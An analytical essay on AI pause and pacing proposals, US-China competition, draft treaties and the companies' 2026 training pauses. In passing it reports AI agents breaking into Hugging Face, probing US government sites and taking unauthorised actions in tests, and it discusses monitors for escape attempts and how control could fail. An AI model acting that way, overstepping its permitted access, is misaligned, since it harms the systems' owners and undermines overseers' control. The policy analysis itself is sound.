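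The developers did sign something together on 29 September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

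- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from accessing systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, although it says laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The accord contains no waiting period or limit on the speed of progress, and a company could satisfy all four layers while scaling as fast as it liked.

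The signatories drew different conclusions from the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. For someone who wants to spend part of the lead, the most useful provisions are the outside auditors, who could later help verify a slowdown, and the regular meetings. The companies could not agree to slow down at those meetings without legal risk, because a president's approval does not exempt them from antitrust law. The accord also includes no Chinese developer, so it offers no assurance that a Chinese rival would use the time for safety too.

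### A year or two, or many years

Amodei hopes that the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly if developers had "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability and used it to advance alignment. The measures proposed so far would gain less time than that. The Project estimates that even the 90-day version of the waiting period would delay the later milestone by about five months. Anthropic's own actions would gain a few weeks. To gain a year, the agency in Amodei's plan would have to make the waiting period much longer or block some training altogether.

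An extra year or two would also use up at least the whole American lead, even at the top of the Politico estimate, if Chinese developers kept going at the same speed. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the lead, but this requires something to slow China too. He relies on export controls and, as far as possible, an agreement with Beijing. If neither works, the United States can slow down for only a few months without losing its lead. That may be enough to fix known problems in a particular model, but it is much less time than he hopes for.

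Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years. The Project does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align an AI far more capable than people, even with AI helping with the research. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough, while acknowledging Amodei never says so outright. Lifland and Amodei also have somewhat different goals. A year of work on current models could greatly reduce the chance of another Hugging Face incident without solving the harder problem of aligning a far more capable AI.

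Neither side can show how long alignment will take. Pachocki's account of two failing methods and a weakening safeguard gives some support to the longer estimate, because a year of testing helps little if researchers lack a method that works. Amodei can reply that researchers have only recently had models worth testing. A wider lead might be enough if alignment takes a year or less, but no plausible American lead is long enough if it takes many years. That is why the Project would have the United States stop first, seek an agreement with China, and spend its lead on a slowdown only if the talks fail.

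## The case for stopping first and seeking an agreement

Few advocates of a pause ask for the unilateral one that Bessent rejected when he said that the United States cannot pause because China won't. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, a supporter keeps proposing a treaty with China while an opponent keeps attacking a pause by America alone. Alexander quotes real advocates to show that the supporter is typical. PauseAI, which he calls the biggest activist group in this area, mainly wants an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the goal is for enough major powers to declare themselves willing to stop that none would lose by it, rather than for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests,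 would start with a conditional pause among company leaders, followed by one between the United States and China and then by the rest of the world.

Bessent's remark could also be a forecast that China would refuse a treaty or cheat on it. The supporter in the dialogue accepts that people should debate this serious objection. But the case for it has to rest on evidence about China, not on the obvious drawbacks of stopping alone.

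Alexander's conclusion that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause is slightly overstated. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to stop before China has agreed to anything, and some people think a single company should stop even if the others don't.

### Pausing before the talks

Lifland argues that pausing AI research and development before the talks would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), American developers would resume work. They would go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down too.

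An offer to stop is easier to believe from a country that has already stopped. But the American lead in AI, which is twelve months at most, would shrink during negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. China could gain by prolonging the talks. The plan works only if the United States recognises in time that the talks have failed, which would be hard because there will always be a case for another round.

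How much a pause would have to raise the chance of an agreement depends partly on how bad a Chinese victory would be. In the invented example used earlier, the total risk was 0.21 without a pause and 0.22 after a pause so long that China probably arrived first. Suppose an agreement would cut the risk to 0.05, and talks without a pause have a 10% chance of success. Even a pause of that length is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success to a little over 15%. But if a safe Chinese victory is a fifth as bad as a catastrophe (a *D* of 0.2), the pause has to raise it to about 44%. Failed talks do much less harm if the pause ends earlier. In the version of the example where the United States probably still arrived first, the pause reduced the risk of catastrophe even without an agreement.

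*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes the kind of agreement the Project hopes for. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the launch post by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026). All AI research becomes public so that each country can see what the others are doing. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier and advance slowly together. The countries also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which, as the name suggests, each could destroy the others' computing power.

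This plan gives up the American lead entirely, so it will not appeal to anyone who sees that lead as the main protection against authoritarian rule. The Project replies that the race is likely to end with humans losing control, and that even a successful race would leave a tiny group in charge of the only superintelligent systems. The Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Writing the plan out in detail helps expose hidden problems, but a story in which both governments act just in time cannot show how likely they are to do so.

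### The draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has produced a more restrictive proposal with a full treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing AI. The agreement would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs.

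| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | A ban, with the same possible exceptions |

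The ban starts well below the frontier. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the permitted computation. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, so they chose a low limit on computation.

To enforce the limits, countries would have to find the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site within 120 days. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would help show whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

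Limits on computation would not work for long by themselves. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that would take about 80 times that limit to train today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training methods that evade monitoring, and on better AI chips. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in former AI research organisations, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

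States outside the agreement would find it hard to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which gives them a reason to join. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its data centres by hacking and, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Members that cheated would face the same measures. To leave, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. These terms are harsh because Scher and colleagues do not think an agreement between the two leading countries is enough. Without worldwide enforcement, they expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years.

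The draft's inspection rules have an awkward gap, because the United States and China could each block surprise inspections of their own sites. The two countries would at first be the only members of the council in charge, and a surprise inspection would need the consent of both. However, a refusal would look very suspicious, and each country would still have its spies and satellites.

AI progress has also made the draft less adequate. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not clearly capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people used existing models, which is more intrusive. Anthropic now says it has met its threshold for automated research, so an agreement signed today would probably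 need those extra controls.

Replacing the chips could make monitoring easier. Weinberg (2026), in *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*, describes a proposal from a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models, and over time most or all of the existing ones would be replaced by chips that run approved models efficiently. The new chips would be of little use for training, so stealing them would not help a cheat much. The group concludes that such a pause could last at least a decade if world leaders preferred pausing and could be confident that others were pausing too, or that they would detect cheating reasonably quickly. This conclusion leaves open how to make leaders willing to pause.

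Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt this long is unlikely to become permanent, because people will not forget about a technology as useful as AI is supposed to be. She compares those who worry that it would to someone burning in a fire who won't let anyone put it out, in case they can never get warm again. The same usefulness would tempt countries to leave early, so an agreement seems more likely to end too soon than to last too long.

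### A race that defeats itself

Even a government that cares only about national security may have reason to want such an agreement. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) start from two assumptions behind the argument for racing: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Without defending either assumption, they argue that anyone who accepts both should not want a race.

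If superintelligence could neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, China would have reason to treat an American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack before the project was finished, perhaps by hacking or with a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping the war would stay small. China might hold back if it did not understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing. It might also hold back if it did not know how far the project had got, but a project of this size would be very hard to hide. If it held back because it expected to win, the race would be too close to leave America any time for safety work. Better security could stop China from keeping up by stealing the model, but that would give it more reason to attack.

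Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims the island as its territory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of its own system. To overpower rivals that also have advanced AI, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast, which is when methods of control are most likely to fail. An escaped system would, by assumption, be stronger than any army. If the system stayed under control, the few people who ran it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over China. Katzke and Futerman think this could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

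They conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint, and that it is possible without perfect monitoring. In their illustrative game, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. It should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. But these payoffs make holding back alone only slightly worse than both racing. A payoff of −10 for holding back alone is closer to how people who fear Chinese domination see it, and the state would then need to be about 58% confident that the other will hold back.

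The argument works best against people who want to race for military supremacy. It is much weaker against people who expect AI to strengthen armies and economies gradually, since a gradual lead gives a rival less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. They also expected that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That now looks doubtful, because Anthropic's Claude is a commercial product that also writes most of the company's code.

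The argument also doesn't support stopping alone for long, because the danger goes away only if both countries show restraint. If the United States stopped and China carried on, the United States would become the country with a reason to attack.

### Why near-equal rivals gain from a truce

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that a shrinking lead is a reason to cooperate, although politicians usually treat it as a reason to speed up. They compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead may sensibly run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race if they can.

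If winning the race is worth 1, losing it is worth −*L* and cancelling it is worth 0, a country should prefer to race only when its chance of winning is above *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 67% if losing is twice as bad as winning is good, and 90% if it is nine times as bad. Two evenly matched countries each have at most a 50% chance, so in both cases they should prefer to cancel. The more each country fears the other's victory, the more both gain from a truce, so that fear, which is the usual argument for racing, is a reason to negotiate. This holds even if neither country worries about misalignment.

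Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that a lead in AI may have increasing returns. For example, a model 5% better than a rival's might capture an extra 5% of the world's output, while one 10% better might capture an extra 20%. They reply that countries that are nearly level gain the least from each step and so should race less. This reply is weaker because small early gains also lead to larger later ones. In the game by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams take greater risks when they find they are nearly level. A truce is therefore more valuable when rivals are close, but the race is also more dangerous if the truce fails.

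A country with a comfortable lead has less to gain from a truce than the country behind it. Alexander's imaginary supporter argues on these grounds that China should have a stronger incentive to pause, because it is losing. By the same reasoning, export controls that widened the American lead would make a truce more attractive to China and less attractive to the United States.

A truce could let both countries keep building the technology. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory, with an American and a Chinese chief executive, that would stay at the frontier and supply both countries with the most powerful systems at the same time. This would preserve the balance of power and might relieve the pressure to cut corners. But a misaligned system from a joint laboratory would be as dangerous as any other, so someone who shares the fears of Scher and colleagues would still want a halt.

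### One company stopping alone

International agreements take time, and some people want AI companies to act before governments do. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticises the most uncompromising version of this view, which he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under SURA, a company that cares about alignment must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it, and its employees should resign.

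Alexander's first choice is a global pause lasting decades, but he wants a fallback in case nobody can get one in time. In the fallback, the most safety-minded companies would stop together at the last possible moment, when they had AI on the brink of superintelligence to help with alignment research. The pause would last as long as their joint lead over the next company. A company that had already dropped out of the race could not take part. Alexander thinks his opponents would give up this chance for, at most, a tiny increase in the odds of a global pause.

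Supporters of a pause by one company think it could improve those odds considerably. Anthropic, for instance, might stop all work on capabilities for three months, move its staff to safety research, let outsiders verify this and ask its rivals to join in. People would take the warning seriously because the company was giving up money to make it. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who have indicated they would stop if others did, would face pressure to follow, and governments might start serious talks. Chinese developers could not catch up much in three months.

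There is a little evidence that a costly gesture gets attention. After Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. But the model's hacking abilities were alarming in themselves and may have prompted the call. Anthropic also gave up much less than it would in a full pause, because it kept training new models. And a call for a new institute falls far short of a decision by OpenAI to stop. Sceptics add that if a company makes this gesture and nobody follows, it will have lost money and influence and cannot try again.

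Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version of the unilateral pause that avoids much of this downside. The company would stop capabilities research on terms that suited it, and move people to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. It would resume training if its rivals did not pause. Alexander might reply that companies should just promise to pause if their rivals do, which requires no sacrifice until the rivals agree. Irving doubts that this is easier, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies seldom do.

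A company following Irving's plan would need the same kind of evidence to decide when to resume, but while unsure it would stay stopped, until it decided that the others won't stop. A company that has made a conditional promise instead keeps training until it has evidence that others will stop, as Anthropic does under its current policy. Inaction under Irving's plan would therefore err on the side of safety, though investors and staff would press hard for a quick decision.

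Part of the disagreement is moral. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should obviously stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He also thinks that employees who resign and raise the alarm have an effect. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Alexander's fallback is in practice the same plan as openly nationalist racing, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to stay ahead of the bad guys. In a reply quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander repeats that he would prefer a mutual pause among governments or, failing that, among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that those companies might not agree on one.

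Buterin is right that the two plans look alike until the final pause. They differ in whether the leaders actually stop at the end, when they would give up the most by stopping, and in how much time they have when they do. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month by then. If that is right, Anthropic would give up little by stopping earlier, at least compared with using its lead to pause alone.

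Supporters of stopping also argue that it hardly matters which company leads. They say that if powerful AI can solve alignment, any leader will use it for that, since no company wants to lose control of its own system. If the problem is extremely hard, they expect Anthropic to fail like everyone else. The argument leaves out the possibility that alignment is moderately hard, in which case a company could succeed only if it were careful.

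## The case that foreign rivalry is not what keeps developers scaling

Some critics doubt that China has much to do with why American developers keep scaling, whereas even the people discussed so far who want developers to stop have treated Chinese competition as a real obstacle. These critics claim that Americans exaggerate the race with China, and that companies use it as a pretext for decisions they really make because of money and American competitors. Either claim can be true without the other, since a chief executive may sincerely fear a race that doesn't exist, and a company may use a real threat as a pretext.

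### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that the race is exaggerated in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 Springer book. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China does compete in AI, but Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the stronger claim that it is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States and turn that into lasting dominance.

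One of his co-authors sets out much of the evidence in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI policy. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about getting industries to use AI. The government has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI by scaling would need. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

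This evidence is more about the Chinese government than about Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and America's frontier models also come from companies, not from a state project. We also can't learn much about secret work from published plans. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says China may well have much better models that it has not released.

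If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, Americans have less reason to fear that China will use AI to dominate them, but they still have reason to worry about a careless Chinese developer. A company that trains a dangerous model to make money, and lets anyone download it, does as much harm as one that trains it to win a race. China may also start racing if it believes that America already is. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

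### Whether the race is a pretext

Companies have often cited China when they wanted something from the government. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's suggestions to the Trump administration for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data.

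Companies also tend to cite the race in support of policies that suit their business. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Both may be sincere, but at least one is wrong about how to win. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

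The way companies lobby on rules and subsidies doesn't show why they keep training stronger models, because a company that would scale anyway would still have reason to use the best available argument against regulation. Critics attribute the scaling to domestic competition instead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one critic saying that the race to AGI is in practice between companies based mainly in the United States.

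In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in Tech Policy Press, Dave Karpf (2026) of George Washington University criticises Amodei's September call for pacing. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern about safety is genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would restrain the company unless the government required them. He predicts that an evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic and earns a fifth of what the staff earn will eventually apply for a job there.

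Delaying the share sale would have shown that Amodei was willing to give up money, but would not have slowed any training run that Anthropic could already afford. Karpf's argument about the evaluators is stronger, because Anthropic can revise a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

The Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*, sees commercial motives even in the call to slow down. In its article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (18 September 2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a Beijing research institute, describes the call as an attempt to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Established companies can afford audits and extra testing, but newcomers may not. The article notes that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion.

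The Global Times has a Chinese interest to defend, since Amodei's essay also asked for tighter controls on chips for China. It cites *The Wall Street Journal* for the claim that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work, although Anthropic had disclosed a partial training pause on 31 August. But David Sacks, who wants America to beat China, also called the proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules written for its own benefit.

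Critics therefore use the profit motive to explain both why companies race and why they ask everyone to slow down. An explanation that fits both is hard to test unless it also predicts when companies will do each.

### What each explanation predicts

| Main pressure | What developers should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign rivals | Speed up after a strong Chinese model appears, and avoid pausing while China is close | A pause soon after a Chinese advance |
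| American rivals | Time releases to match other American companies, and restart before one of them can get ahead | A long pause while an American rival carries on |
| Customers and investors | Protect products and revenue, and make safety announcements when they help a share sale | Expensive safety measures that hold back products |

The strongest example of foreign pressure is DeepSeek's release on 20 January 2025 of R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at a much lower price. A week later, Altman wrote on X that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. This is unusually direct evidence that a Chinese model made an American developer hurry, but releasing a finished model sooner is different from training the next one faster. Three days before R1 appeared, Altman had already promised OpenAI's next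 reasoning model, o3-mini, for around the end of January, and it came out on 31 January.

Amodei reacted differently, arguing that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with the usual fall in AI prices. He used the occasion to defend chip controls. Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had revoked it on the day DeepSeek released the model, so R1 is very unlikely to have been the reason.

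In June 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that matched the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios. The release impressed prominent people in Silicon Valley and revived the argument about how soon China would catch up, but Axios does not report that any American developer changed its plans. Around the same time, OpenAI made its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and less restricted. OpenAI could have been responding to China, but it could equally have been responding to Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 the updated model outperformed on important tests. OpenAI probably began work on the update before GLM-5.2 came out.

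Within about two months of GLM-5.2's release, both companies had paused part of their training, which is the opposite of what the simplest version of the foreign-rivalry explanation predicts.

### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI began pausing some work in July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company first halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted them one at a time under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, but smaller runs continued. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)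 reports that work on products for customers also continued.

Another reason for caution was Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, at which its safety policy called for a pause. OpenAI said it would hold back the largest run until it had tested its safeguards and had more evidence that the models were aligned. It required stronger isolation from the internet for the work that had stopped over security. Its announcement doesn't mention China or any competitor, although Pachocki told reporters that it was important to build tools for coordinating pacing "across labs and across countries".

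Anthropic revealed on 31 August that it had also paused some training, for several weeks, after its models took unauthorised actions in security tests. On 14 August, it had said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Four days later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented OpenAI's pause as a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Most of Anthropic's paused training had resumed by 31 August, so the pause had probably begun by mid-August, when the company was still saying publicly that it did not need one.

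Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the pause covered the riskier training environments, which are simulated tasks used to train its unreleased models. Anthropic restarted most of them after building a system to monitor for attempts to escape or attack a test environment. It kept some closed until staff could check them by hand or the monitor had been improved. Anthropic did not mention foreign competition as a reason to restart.

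OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

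These episodes show that developers can pause, at least briefly, while China is close, but they are a weak test of whether competition from China would stop them from pausing for longer. Stopping all work for two weeks would use up about 4% to 8% of a lead of six to twelve months over China, but nearly a quarter of a two-month lead over the nearest American rival. The real pauses used up less time because much of the work continued, but American competitors were still the more immediate threat. OpenAI and Anthropic paused anyway, and neither made its pause depend on the other's.

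The companies' next releases look more like the result of domestic rivalry. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it disclosed its pause, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early the same month. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* gives another possible sign of haste, though Anthropic has not explained why it skipped the tests. The close timing could easily be chance. If each company released a major model every two months, a release by one would fall within a week of a release by the other almost a quarter of the time.

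The companies' stated reasons for restarting may be true but incomplete. Even if new safeguards made it possible for a company to restart, competition can explain how strong it required those safeguards to be. OpenAI, for example, was rewriting its safety policy just as Astra appeared to reach the level at which that policy called for a pause. It said most of the policy dated from 2023, when many of the risks were theoretical. That is a good reason to rewrite it, but a company under competitive pressure would also want a more flexible policy.

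Neither company cited China. If Chinese competition had been their main reason to restart, they would have had little cause to hide it, since it would have been a more respectable reason in Washington than fear of losing customers. But they were announcing safety measures, not defending their whole strategy, so the omission is only modest evidence that China was not the main reason. Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 likewise referred to competitors in general, not to China.

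In the week of OpenAI's second pause, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and meant to stay ahead. He had publicly given the same reason for postponing the executive order in May. Whatever drives the companies, the argument about China therefore helps keep them racing each other, by making it harder to pass a rule that would slow them all at once.

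### Customers, investors and staff

OpenAI and Anthropic both had strong financial reasons to keep scaling that summer. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes each as trying to look more careful than the other without slowing down so much that it lost customers to a better model. Both were also planning share sales at valuations that rested mostly on future growth. Anthropic reportedly planned to tell investors that it could eventually compete for more than $30 trillion in revenue.

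Anthropic has also committed to large purchases of computing power. Global Times lists deals worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, more than $100 billion for Amazon over ten years, and about $1.25 billion a month for SpaceX. Anthropic would owe SpaceX nearly $600 million for two weeks even if it left the computers idle, though in practice it could use them to serve customers or do safety research. These bills give Anthropic a reason to keep revenue growing whatever China does. Elon Musk runs both SpaceX and xAI, so he competes with Anthropic while selling it the computing power to scale.

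Financial pressure can be a reason to slow down. A company about to sell shares may lose more from another break-in by its agents than from a two-week delay. It also has to keep its researchers. Several senior safety staff had already left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if it had not paused. Competition for staff is mostly domestic, and here it made a pause more attractive.

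The companies' choices about which work to stop reveal more about their motives than the fact that they stopped. OpenAI held back its largest research run and kept its products going, as one would expect if revenue came first. A developer that mainly feared a Chinese breakthrough might have done the reverse, although OpenAI may have been stopping its most dangerous work first. Anthropic's choices fit the commercial explanation less well. Starting in April, months before it disclosed any incidents, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month. Better security protects a business too, but a company that cared only about growth probably wouldn't have given up so much product development while preparing for a share sale.

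Within about three months, a strong Chinese model appeared, AI agents attacked real systems, and two rivals prepared to go public. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each of these pressures mattered, because none was ever absent long enough to show what the companies would do without it. Most importantly, no American developer has yet had to decide whether to resume scaling when all its American rivals had stopped and only Chinese developers continued.

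### Cheap Chinese models

Foreign and financial pressures also overlap, because Chinese developers compete for American customers. A growing number of American companies use Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adapt. According to Global Times, Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in a spring 2026 report, more than American models. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies objected after reports of possible restrictions on Chinese models.

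The Global Times has an interest in advertising this success, but China's opponents in Congress describe the same trend. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees treat it as a security risk and give Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. But the download figure exaggerates China's share of the market, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell their best models as online services that nobody can download.

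Competition for customers gives developers a reason to scale that has nothing to do with who will dominate the world. If a cheap Chinese model catches up with each new American one after six months, the American developer can charge a high price for about six months before it needs a better model or a lower price. If the gap narrows to three months, the developer has half as long to earn back what it spent on training. A close follower can therefore push the leader to move faster even if the follower only wants customers.

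Chinese competition can therefore be a real reason to keep scaling and not merely a pretext, although it threatens a developer's income more than the country's security. If American developers agreed to slow down together, none would lose customers to an American rival that kept going, but all of them could still lose customers to Chinese models that kept improving.

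## How close foreign models are in dangerous capabilities

Nearly every view described so far depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. American and British government testers published several measurements in 2026, and most put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The evidence is strongest for hacking. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a Chinese model anyone can download attacked simulated company networks about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. There is much less evidence about biological weapons and automated AI research.

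### Turning test scores into months

The simplest way to express a gap in months is to find an earlier American model with about the same score and count the time between the two releases. AISI used this method in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai) released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, so AISI put the gap on those tasks at four months.

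The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, using a method from educational testing that estimates models' capabilities and tasks' difficulties together. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In CAISI's May 2026 evaluation, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. CAISI also fitted a trend line to each country's best models and found that the American line was about eight months ahead.

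How far V4 Pro appears to trail the best American models depends on the choice of tests. It roughly matched the two-month-old Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but only the eight-month-old GPT-5 on the benchmarks CAISI had chosen in advance. V4 Pro scored 90% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 91% for Opus 4.6, and beat it in mathematics. But it scored only 44% on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, where Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers cannot train on a private test, even by accident. Some public tests have also become too easy to separate the best models. On one set of mathematics problems, for example, GLM-5.2 outscored Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

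Testers can also change the result by giving the models more time or computing power. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But extra time or computing power may help the stronger model more. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu, a Chinese company, ran a timed test of how many attacks each model could develop. After two hours, Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, had finished 105 tasks and the American model Mythos 5 had finished 181. Over the next four hours, GLM-5.3 finished another 25 and Mythos 5 another 66.

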